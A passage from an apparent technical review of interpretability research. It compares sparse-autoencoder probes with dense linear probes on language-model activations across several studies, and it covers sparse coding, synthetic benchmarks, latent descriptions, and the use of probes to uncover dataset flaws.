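The method resembles the pruning test on SAE latents in that both use a language model to judge which directions are relevant. Its gain may have been larger because principal components have no threshold that could set them to zero on a new kind of text, as happened with the living-room latent. The language model also had 100 candidates to choose from instead of eight. However, the two experiments used different tasks and models, and Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training dataset, without an SAE probe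 for comparison.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The tests of SAE probes differ in several ways at once:

| Test | What changed | Tokens read | Special SAE training data | Better probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, converted prompts | language and encoding | all | biology | SAE |
| Bricken and colleagues, prompts by people (Sonnet) | who wrote them | all or last | biology | dense, slightly |
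| Kantamneni and colleagues | language, names, difficulty | last | none | dense |
| Smith and colleagues | source and disguise | all | chat | dense |
| Heindrich and colleagues | kind of question | last | none | varied |
| Goodfire | generated to real messages | each one | Japanese | SAE |

The type of change between training and test texts doesn't by itself explain which probe does better. SAE probes did better than dense probes on Anthropic's translated prompts but worse on Kantamneni and colleagues' translated phrases. When probes were trained on synthetic texts and tested on real ones, the SAE probe did better in Goodfire's experiment and the dense probe did better in the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet.

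Pooling may explain why the two translation tests disagree. The Anthropic probe could use any relevant latent that fired anywhere in a prompt. A harmful request normally contains many relevant words, so if some latents fail in Korean, others may still fire. The living-room probe depended on one phrase and on the latents active at the last token. But pooling isn't always enough to make SAE probes better than dense ones. Smith and colleagues also took maxima over the whole prompt, and dense probes still did better. In their task, the model seemed to gather the relevant information at the end of the user's message, so pooling added little.

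Two of the studies varied the SAE's training data, so the evidence for its effect is more direct. Extra biology text helped the Anthropic SAE probe on synthetic prompts, and chat data halved the gap for Smith and colleagues. Goodfire and Anthropic both trained SAEs for the task, while the living-room latent came from a general-purpose SAE trained mostly on English. An SAE trained on text that expresses a concept in several languages should be more likely to learn one latent for all of them. Specialised training data can't be the whole explanation either, because SAE probes that had it still didn't win on harmful intent or on the prompts written by people.

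The dense probe's score also matters because it limits how much an SAE probe can improve on it. The score was 0.90 on Anthropic's converted prompts but 0.999 on harmful intent, which left almost no room for improvement. The type of classifier also differed, at least for Goodfire's result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* includes classifier capacity among the things a matched study should vary. For shifted texts, such a study could start with the French living-room sentences and compare last-token and pooled probes on a mostly English SAE and on a multilingual one, with an attention probe as the dense baseline.

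## Whether better dictionaries would change the result

Every SAE probe described so far depends on what one particular SAE learned. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the negative results to this dependence. They argue that language models do store concepts as sparse combinations of directions, but that SAEs are bad at recovering them. If so, a method that found the right directions, and correctly identified which ones each activation uses, might beat a dense probe.

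### Solving for each code separately

An SAE's encoder produces the whole code in a single pass. Sparse coding, an older technique, has no encoder. It keeps a dictionary D and solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation a, choosing the code z that minimises

½‖a − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_W|)

This is a linear regression with an L1 penalty, in which the dictionary directions are the inputs and the d numbers of the activation are the values to fit. Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve it with FISTA, an algorithm from 2009 that starts with every latent at zero and repeats two steps:

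1. Calculate the current error, a − Dz, and change each latent by η times the dot product of its direction with that error, where η is a small step size.
2. Move every latent towards zero by ηλ, and set it to exactly zero if it is smaller than that.

FISTA speeds this up with momentum, which carries each round a little further in the direction of the previous one. It usually takes 100 to 300 rounds and has no learned parameters apart from the dictionary.

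Suppose two dictionary directions overlap, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the first concept is present, so that a = (2, 0). The dot products are 2 and 1.2. An encoder that used these directions would give the second latent a value of 1.2, although its concept is absent. A threshold of 1.5 would remove this false positive, but it would also silence the second latent when its concept really was present with a value of 1.2. The two repeated steps, with λ = 0.1, η = 0.625 and no momentum, give these codes instead:

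| Rounds | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 0 |
| many | 1.90 | 0 |

As the first latent grows, it leaves less of the activation for the second to explain. If only the second concept is present, with a value of 1.2, the same procedure ends at (0, 1.1). An SAE could learn encoder weights that cancel the overlap between two directions in two dimensions, but it can't cancel every overlap when it has many more directions than dimensions.

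This accuracy takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 2 2B, with d = 2,304 and W = 16,384, a round of FISTA takes about 75 million multiplications, so 200 rounds take about 15 billion, compared with about 38 million for an SAE encoder of the same width. FISTA also has to compute every latent, even if the probe uses only a few.

### Learning the dictionary

FISTA needs a dictionary, which nobody has for a real language model. Dictionary learning finds one by alternating between two steps. The first holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the codes of a batch of activations. The second holds the codes fixed and adjusts the dictionary's directions to reduce the reconstruction error, keeping each direction's length at 1 or less. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the combination DL-FISTA. Like SAE training, it uses no labels, but an SAE has to learn a dictionary that works with the codes its encoder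 can produce.

### Tests with known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from 50 to 10,000 concepts, with 10 active at once in most experiments. Each concept had a random direction, and each active concept had a random value between 0 and 1. The label was whether the first concept's value exceeded 0.5. This concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the OOD test data. This extends the three-concept example to realistic numbers of concepts.

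Each method produced a code, and the same kind of logistic regression then predicted the label from it. The dense baseline had extra supervision, since it first learned to predict the true value of every concept from the activation.

FISTA with the true dictionary reached an OOD accuracy of about 0.97 at every size. With up to 500 concepts, DL-FISTA reached 0.92 and the dense probe 0.83. Above 500, DL-FISTA fell behind the dense probe. (The paper's conclusion gives this limit as 1,000 concepts.) SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

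They also measured how well the codes matched the true concept values, by pairing each concept with a latent and averaging the correlations. A perfect code scores 1. DL-FISTA's score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts, but it was nearly as high on new combinations as on familiar ones. They infer that the low score came from its dictionary rather than from difficulty with new combinations. The true dictionary scored at least 0.95 according to the results section and at least 0.83 according to the conclusion. Either way, its codes were much better than any learned ones at large scale.

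A shortage of data may partly explain the decline at scale. These experiments used 5,000 training examples with 10 active concepts each, so with 5,000 concepts, each concept appeared only about ten times. In a separate test with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of examples grew from 100 to 1,000. With 1,000 examples, its OOD accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the dense probe. More data helped the SAEs much less. The TopK and ReLU versions' scores levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and the JumpReLU version's score fell below 0.1.

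Language model activations seem to have enough dimensions for the active concepts to be recovered. With the true dictionary, recovery became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions, d, exceeded about 2s × ln(m/s), where m is the number of concepts and s is the number active at once. For a million concepts with 100 active, that is about 1,840 dimensions, and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. But the activations in this test were exactly sparse, free of noise and built from random directions, so FISTA is likely to do worse on real activations.

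### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the fault lay in the dictionary or the encoder by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. This barely improved the match with the true concepts. The codes scored between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either method, while DL-FISTA scored between 0.75 and 0.95 with its own dictionary. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of zero made no difference after 100 rounds, because the optimisation problem has a single minimum.

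They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, which is too low for any method of computing codes to make up for. The TopK SAE activated the correct number of latents, about ten, but only 3% of them were the right ones.

The TopK results with 100 concepts suggest that a one-pass encoder can perform poorly even with a good dictionary. The dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and FISTA scored about 0.87 with it. The SAE's own codes scored no more than 0.45 in the data-quantity experiment, which also had 100 concepts, and only about half of the latents that the encoder activated were correct. Replacing the encoder therefore helped this SAE a great deal. In the harder case of 5,000 concepts, a better choice of λ helped a little, raising the score from about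 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. The results still support blaming the dictionary when there are thousands of concepts.

A more powerful encoder isn't an obvious remedy. In the three-concept example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer with 256 units. It then recovered the concept values almost perfectly for the pairs in the training data, but wrongly assigned every activation from the new pair to one of those training pairs.

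### Learned sparse coding on real activations

With a real language model, researchers can't check a code against the true concepts, but they can check how well it predicts labels. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs. They trained DL-FISTA and a TopK SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and then fitted a logistic regression to each code. These are the test accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs:

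| Dataset | DL-FISTA | TopK SAE | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, set 1 | 96.96 | 95.71 | 96.86 |
| Occupations, set 2 | 95.53 | 93.55 | 95.28 |
| Occupations, set 3 | 93.47 | 92.21 | 93.11 |
| Amazon reviews | 91.89 | 89.65 | 91.55 |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 96.97 | 95.45 | 96.80 |
| GitHub code | 96.71 | 96.33 | 96.83 |
| News topics | 94.93 | 94.62 | 94.55 |
| European Parliament texts | 99.87 | 99.50 | 99.94 |
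| Mean | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 1.16 points on average, which is enough to remove the SAE's deficit relative to the dense probe. This is good evidence that a different sparse-coding method can preserve more of the information a classifier needs.

DL-FISTA beats the dense probe by only 0.17 points, or fewer than two texts in a thousand. The standard errors of the two means are 0.06 and 0.04, so the lead is unlikely to come from differences between training runs. But those errors don't include variation from the choice of test texts, and the dense probe won on two of the eight datasets. For most purposes, a gain this small would not justify using hundreds of times as much computation as an SAE.

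An earlier test on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, gave 92.38% for DL-FISTA and 92.21% for both the SAE and the dense probe. (The table's caption names Gemma, but the text attributes these numbers to Pythia.) The difference is about the size of the variation between runs. The dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than a typical public SAE, so the result is weak evidence of what either method can do with more training.

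These tests don't show that sparse coding helps where its supporters expect it to. The Pythia probes had 4,000 labelled examples per task, so a prior could add little. The test texts also resembled the training texts, whereas DL-FISTA's large lead on artificial data came from tests on new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

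### SAEs and dense probes when the features are known

The artificial data in these experiments had no structure beyond random combinations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 known concepts, called "features" in the paper, in 768 dimensions. Individual features fire on between 0.05% and 40% of activations, and an average of 34 are active at once. Most belong to hierarchies, the kind of structure that causes absorption. In a hierarchy like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", a child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time.

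They trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. To score an SAE, they matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and calculated how well the latent's firing detected that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for dense probes trained on the same kind of activations.

This is a real gap, but the two scores came from unequal supervision:

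| | SAE latents | Dense probes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled activations for training | none | 1.6 million |
| Cut-off for a positive | anything above zero | tuned on labels for each feature |
| Features scored | each latent's closest match | the 4,096 most frequent |
| Inputs per feature | one latent | 768 coordinates |

The true feature directions helped match latents to features but weren't used to train the SAE. A classifier trained on labels could raise the cut-off to remove false positives, combine several latents or choose a better one. The comparison therefore shows that a single latent rarely works as a finished detector, but not how an SAE probe would compare with a dense probe trained on the same labels.

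The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, too few to give each feature its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect any SAE to have fewer latents than a real language model has features. They think a good SAE should still represent some of the features cleanly, and that current SAEs mix features together instead.

The dense probes' average AUC of 0.9999 is also informative about superposition, because a linear readout isn't guaranteed to work at the benchmark's 768 dimensions. With 16,384 features and 34 active at once, the worst-case formula for linear recovery gives a requirement of about 2,000 dimensions, while the formula for nonlinear recovery gives about 210, ignoring constants in both.

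This needn't contradict the dense probe's accuracy of 0.68 in one of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, because the tasks differ. In *SynthSAEBench*, a probe has to tell whether a feature is present. An active feature typically has a value between 4 and 5, while the interference along a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1. In the other test, a probe has to tell values just above 0.5 from values just below it, and the typical interference is about 0.25 with random directions of length 1. That test's examples also contain new combinations, unlike those in *SynthSAEBench*. Superposition is therefore a much smaller problem for a dense probe that detects whether a clear concept is present in familiar kinds of text.

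### Whether newer SAE designs probe better

If poor dictionaries explain the weak results, probes should improve as SAEs do. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including the original ReLU version, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. All the SAEs had about 16,000 latents and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each design, they used the L0 with the highest average test AUC across their datasets.

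With k = 16 and plentiful labels, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They may also have done slightly better when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong. With only eight designs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a modest trend. It does rule out a dramatic improvement in probing from a year of progress in SAE design.

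*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) presents a more recent design, the "matched filter" SAE. It first multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds a bias. Each latent then takes the dot product of the result with a unit vector, and the SAE keeps the K largest positive values. The same unit vectors serve as the dictionary, whereas an ordinary SAE learns its encoder and dictionary directions separately. Removing the learned matrices made probes considerably less accurate.

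Noroozi and colleagues tested the design with the standard SAEBench probing method. The method averages each latent over the tokens of a text, selects between 1 and 32 latents by their class means and fits a logistic regression. It uses 36 tasks from eight datasets, with 4,000 training examples per task. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE beat the TopK and Gemma Scope SAEs in the comparison at both layers tested. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, it improved on those SAEs only marginally. It did about as well as an existing Matryoshka SAE on one layer and worse on the other, when both SAEs had about 32,000 latents with 40 active at once.

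The contrast between the two benchmarks is a reason to be cautious about gains that appear only on SAEBench. SAEBench's tasks come from few datasets, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe its scores as too noisy to detect small improvements from one design to another. The broader benchmark also contains harder tasks.

Noroozi and colleagues say that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objections in the 113-dataset study, but their experiments do not support this. The objection was that SAE probes do not beat a dense probe that can use every coordinate of the raw activation. Noroozi and colleagues compare against a much weaker baseline, a classifier that gets only as many coordinates of the activation as it would get latents, which is at most 32 out of 2,304 on SAEBench.

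The same distinction applies to another result in the paper. Before training any SAE, Noroozi and colleagues removed the parts of the activation that had the least average influence on the model's final layer, keeping 1,536 dimensions. This made probes on a few coordinates more accurate on SAEBench. Removing dimensions can't make new dense probes possible, because any dense probe on the reduced activation is equivalent to one on the original. It could still help by making bad probes less likely to be learned.

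### Better reconstruction without better probes

A dictionary can improve by the usual measures without improving probes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines models in which a few coordinates take very large values on some tokens. In the ten language models studied, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer. An SAE can score well on reconstruction because it reproduces this direction well. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

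SAEs trained from different random starting points also rebuilt this direction from different sets of latents. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had a close match in another training run. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, then adding it back to the output, raised the share of matching latents to between 73% and 99.5% and reduced the error on the remaining variance by up to 33.9%.

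These large improvements hardly affected probing. The researchers trained probes with 20 latents on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotion. For every model, the average difference in accuracy between the standard and corrected SAEs was less than one percentage point, with individual differences ranging from −2.44 to +3.13 points. A likely reason is that the latents for the dominant direction made up only about 1% of the dictionary. Probes use the latents that best predict the label, so they may rarely have used these.

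Other evidence also suggests that better reconstruction does not always come with better probing. In *SynthSAEBench*, the Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor F1. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but identified the features worse, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

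This gives some reason to doubt that more careful inference will fix SAEs, although it doesn't refute the case for FISTA. Matching pursuit never revises a value after setting it, so an early mistake affects every later choice, whereas FISTA adjusts all the latents together until they converge. But both methods learn their dictionaries by minimising reconstruction error, which may be part of the problem.

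Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, seems to help probes. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found that whitening improved sparse probing for ReLU and TopK SAEs even though it made reconstruction worse. Noroozi and colleagues added a learned matrix to their SAE with the same idea in mind. The improvement in probing makes sense if squared error leads SAEs to neglect low-variance concepts, since whitening gives those concepts more weight in the loss.

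### How much a perfect dictionary could help

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. A rough calculation with numbers like those in *SynthSAEBench* suggests how that advantage would depend on the number of labels.

Suppose a concept adds 4.5 to the activation along its direction, everything else adds random noise with a variance of 1 in each of 768 dimensions, and a simple dense probe uses the difference between the class means as its weights. With N labelled examples, half of them positive, its expected AUC is about

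Φ(Δ²/√(2(Δ² + 4d/N)))

where Δ = 4.5, d = 768 and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term 4d/N comes from errors in the estimated class means.

| Labelled examples | AUC of the dense probe |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

A perfect dictionary would have a latent that fires exactly when the concept is present, with an AUC of 1, and 20 labeled examples would normally be enough to find it. It would therefore improve on a dense probe's AUC by about 0.14 with 20 labels, 0.02 with 100 and almost nothing with 1,000. The gain would be smaller for real activations if most of their variance lies along a few directions, because a dense probe then needs fewer labels.

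The calculation also assumes that the label matches a single feature, which may not be true of a question such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. If the answer depends weakly on hundreds of features, the probe would still have to learn hundreds of weights, even with a perfect dictionary.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing this on small models whose true features are known, such as models trained on board games. *SynthSAEBench* could partly serve this purpose because it can generate any number of labelled activations. A researcher could use the same 20 examples to train a dense probe, a probe on SAE latents and a probe on the true features, then repeat the test with labels that depend on one, ten or a hundred features.

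## What SAE probes reveal about data and classifiers

SAE probes might be worth using even if they are no more accurate than dense probes, because people can interpret them. If every latent has an accurate description, a person can see which concepts raised a particular text's score. A dense probe's weights apply to activation coordinates, which have no clear individual meaning.

SAE probes usually become more accurate with more latents, but they also become harder to read. A person can check 16 latent descriptions, while some of the pooled probes used every latent in the SAE.

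### How a latent gets its description

SAE training produces latents without names, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of this procedure:

1. Run the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, show Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the tokens that activate the latent marked and their values listed.
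3. Have the model write a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give a language model the description and a mixture of new passages, and have it predict which ones activate the latent.

The description depends on which passages are chosen in the second step. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the passages with the highest activations often gave specific descriptions that didn't fit the weaker activations. Sampling evenly across strong and weak activations could make the description too vague to be useful. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to show patterns that extend over longer texts. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 latents, 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens, so there were no passages from which to describe them.

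The fourth step is to test the description as a classifier. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't. A balanced test like this can give high scores to overly broad descriptions. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 10,000, and its description fits all of those passages and 2% of the others. The description would score 99% on the balanced test, but in ordinary text, only about one in 200 of the passages it fits would activate the latent.

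### How descriptions go wrong

Kantamneni and colleagues found the best single latent for each of their datasets and had GPT-4o describe it. The best latent for classifying whether a place is in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, so it evidently responds to Italian concepts. But GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone choosing latents by description would have rejected it.

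Two language models can also describe the same latent differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described one of the eight living-room latents as responding to places and attractions, often in travel, while GPT-4o described it as responding to events, activities or items in particular settings. The same latent can be used to identify clickbait headlines with an AUC of 0.967, which readers would not expect from either description.

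Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, separate errors in the description from defects in the SAE:

| Failure | Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed syntax | description | It omits a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending |
| Missed context | description | It omits a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | SAE | The latent fires on texts with nothing in common |
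| Incoherent splitting | SAE | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily |

The Italy description is an example of missed context. A low score in the fourth step could result from a bad description or from a latent with no coherent meaning, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Splitting a concept incoherently may not lower the score at all, because each half looks sensible by itself.

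Language models both write and grade the descriptions of latents, so errors they share can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues built a tool that compares descriptions from three models under three scoring methods and helps people choose which latents to inspect. Agreement between the models is only indirect evidence that a description is accurate, since they may have the same biases. The surest check is to read the texts that activate the latent.

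### A formatting pattern in synthetic prompts

In the Anthropic experiments on prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues looked up the texts that activated the SAE probe's most important latents. One latent fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, and the probe gave it a large negative weight, so formatting instructions counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The latent fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

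Removing the latent and retraining the probe lowered performance on most of the synthetic datasets but made no difference on prompts written by people, as one would expect if the latent had picked up an accident of how the synthetic prompts were made. The robustness test described earlier showed that the dense probe had learned the same pattern.

That result also suggests how to find the pattern without an SAE. If formatting instructions lower the dense probe's score, passages containing them should be among the lowest-scoring when the probe runs over a large collection of text. Bricken and colleagues tried a weaker alternative, examining the individual activation coordinates with the largest weights. The patterns they found had much less effect on either probe. A single coordinate reveals little about what a dense probe has learned, because the probe's direction combines thousands of them.

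The decision trees from the same experiments are easier to read than a weighted sum. A simplified example with two levels used three latents, all related to dangerous pathogens. Its cut-offs were close to zero, so each step essentially checked whether a latent had fired. Bricken and colleagues scored larger trees with five levels, which allow up to 31 yes-or-no questions, at most five of which are applied to any one prompt. These trees did worse than logistic regression, so the team suggests using trees only where ease of understanding matters more than performance.

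### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

CoLA is a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In an SAE with about a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76 on this task. They read the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

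To estimate how common such errors were, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In the dataset's original 2019 check, a vote of native speakers had differed from 13%.

The dense probe, a logistic regression on raw activations, led to the same discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues took the sentences labelled grammatical and listed those the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The tobacco sentence was on this list too, along with "Susan hopes herself to sleep."

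The latent did have an advantage on held-out sentences where the vote disagreed with the label. Of three classifiers trained on the original labels, the one using only this latent was the most accurate on these sentences, followed by an SAE probe with k = 128, with a dense probe well behind.

On all held-out sentences together, though, the three classifiers and the original labels matched the vote about equally often. This means that the latent's advantage came at a cost. Compared with copying the original labels, a classifier gains a correct answer each time it reverses a label that the vote disputes, and loses one each time it reverses a label that the vote supports. If its overall accuracy equals that of the labels, the gains and losses must be equal:

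disputed labels reversed = undisputed labels reversed

About half of each classifier's disagreements with the labels were therefore justified, according to the vote. For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 sentences have disputed labels. The latent might disagree with 150 disputed and 150 undisputed labels, and the dense probe with 50 of each. The latent would find three times as many disputed labels, but a person would also have to check three times as many false alarms.

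The vote may be wrong too. If the human figure of 13% is closer to the truth, nearly half of the disputed labels could be correct. Two of the five sentences that activated the latent most strongly end in phrases like "and seduce Ishtar he did". This word order is unusual but grammatical, yet the vote labeled both ungrammatical. The dense probe's top five sentences all look clearly ungrammatical. The latent may have matched the vote partly because both flag unusual wording as an error.

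This case doesn't contradict the earlier results on wrong labels, because those labels were flipped at random and CoLA's errors are probably not random.

### Punctuation in a human-or-AI dataset

Another of the 113 datasets is for classifying whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. One latent had an AUC of 0.82 on this task, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Its automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not mention punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered the pattern by looking at where the latent fired.

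The last token was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human texts. Since the probes read only the last token's activation, they could do well by detecting this difference without learning anything about how people and ChatGPT write.

A dense probe also exposed this flaw. The researchers ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and averaged its score for each distinct token. Most of the tokens with the highest averages were punctuation marks.

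A related problem affected three news-topic datasets. The same latent was the best single predictor in all three, with AUCs between 0.988 and 0.991. If each task separates one topic from the rest, no latent could score this well on all three by detecting topics, because a single number can separate at most two topics from the others, the one with the highest values and the one with the lowest. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the scores to text length. The latent also had an AUC of 1.00 on the task of identifying short texts, which supports their explanation.

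The repetition is easy to notice because every SAE probe uses latents from the same numbered list. Dense probes for different tasks each have their own direction, and a researcher would have to suspect that those directions had something in common before thinking to compare them.

### Several causes behind one score

A dense probe combines all the patterns it has learned into one score, so its highest-scoring tokens mainly reflect the pattern that raises the score most. Suppose the score rises by 5 on a full stop, by 2 on a list marker and by 1 on a polite phrase. In a large collection of text, nearly all the highest-scoring tokens will be full stops. An SAE probe could have a separate latent for each pattern, and a researcher could find all three by examining the latents it uses.

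Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this as a theoretical advantage of SAE probes. The two dataset flaws they found don't test it, because in each case the pattern was strong enough to dominate the dense probe's ranking. They had also found both flaws with latents first, so they knew what to look for in the dense results.

A dense probe might recover the weaker patterns one at a time. After finding the full stops, a researcher could remove them from the texts, retrain the probe and rank the tokens again, repeating this for every pattern. Latents don't always separate causes neatly either, because of splitting and absorption. To compare the two methods directly, a researcher could plant several known flaws in a dataset and count how many each method finds in a fixed time.

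### Discovering concepts and detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. In probing, the researcher names a concept in advance and looks for texts that contain it, whereas in discovery the researcher starts with an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline, and looks for concepts that predict it. A familiar concept still counts as unknown if nobody knew that it predicted the outcome.

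Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, developed by Movva and others. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how the method encodes each document with an SAE, selects the latents that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. The selection can use a linear regression with an L1 penalty, so the method is in effect an SAE probe, used more for the latents it selects than for its predictions.

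Peng and colleagues explain why an unreliable latent does less harm here. The researcher needs the latent only to find a candidate concept, because a language model can then label every text for that concept. Suppose 200 of 1,000 headlines contain some concept and get 12 clicks on average, while the others get 10. A latent that fires on only half of the 200, and on no others, is a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.75. But the headlines on which it fires average 12 clicks and the rest average 10.2, so the difference is still easy to see. Labelling all 1,000 headlines then gives the correct difference of 2 clicks.

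This check protects against latents that miss some texts, but not against bad descriptions. Suppose a latent for Italian concepts predicted clicks but was described as "names of researchers". A language model would label the headlines for names of researchers, and the researcher would find little effect and miss that Italian concepts predict clicks. The method also can't suggest a concept that the dictionary lacks.

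The formatting instructions and the final punctuation fit the argument well, since nobody had asked in advance whether either predicted the label. CoLA fits less well, because grammaticality was already the known concept and the discovery was that some labels were wrong. But a dense probe exposed both flaws that Kantamneni and colleagues found, so the fact that a task involves discovery doesn't show that it needs an SAE.

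The evidence on hypothesis generation also lacks a comparison with a stronger dense baseline. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than its competitors, and that raters found them more helpful. The competitors included prompting a language model, topic models, and selecting individual coordinates of a text embedding (a vector that represents a whole text). Individual coordinates are again a weak baseline. A complete dense direction, described from its highest-scoring texts, would be stronger, though it would yield only one hypothesis at a time.

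The distinction also doesn't fully separate successes from failures. Goodfire was detecting a known concept, personal data, yet its SAE probe did best on real messages. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider problems involving known concepts more important.

SAEs have a clearer advantage when there are no labels, because a dense probe can't be trained without them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of latents that occur together unusually often but have unrelated descriptions. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model, they found that latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the responses. Many responses to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope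 it is correct".

Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, but also for some coding problems. A language model given the same data in batches did not find the connection. Although a method that searches every pair of latents is no longer a probe, this result is good evidence that SAEs can find patterns nobody thought to label.

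### Practical costs

Describing SAE latents is cheap, but checking the descriptions costs more. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million latents with their procedure would cost about $200. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, $5 to describe them and $45 to score the descriptions. At that rate, describing and scoring every latent in an SAE with 131,072 latents would cost about $12,000, while the 16 latents in a small probe would cost about $1.50.

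Many users don't have to produce descriptions of latents themselves, because the website Neuronpedia already has descriptions and example texts for popular SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage over dense probes, since each dense probe learns a new direction that has no existing page. Existing descriptions may still need work. Jiang and colleagues had the descriptions of the 200 most important latents rewritten before comparing the outputs of different models.

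The amount of computation a probe needs depends on whether the researcher has saved the model's activations. Running Gemma 2 9B takes roughly 9 billion multiplications per token, whichever probe is used. Computing 131,072 SAE latents adds about 5%, and computing a million adds about 40%, while a dense probe adds almost nothing. The activations for 2.8 million tokens take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Once they are on disk, a researcher can rank all the tokens with a new dense probe in seconds, without running the language model again.

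SAEs do better against language models that read the data directly. Jiang and colleagues found that these models used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method to describe how datasets differ, partly because the SAE's codes can be reused for each new comparison. Ordinary text embeddings needed even less compute but gave less control over which properties to compare.

Bricken and colleagues warn that using latents in a deployed classifier adds significant complexity, and that raw activations may be preferable when performance matters most. But inspecting the training data requires the SAE only once, before deployment. A developer can use latents to find a formatting or punctuation pattern, correct the data, and then train and deploy a dense probe. Smith and colleagues similarly used SAE latents to clean the prompts for their experiment on harmful intent.
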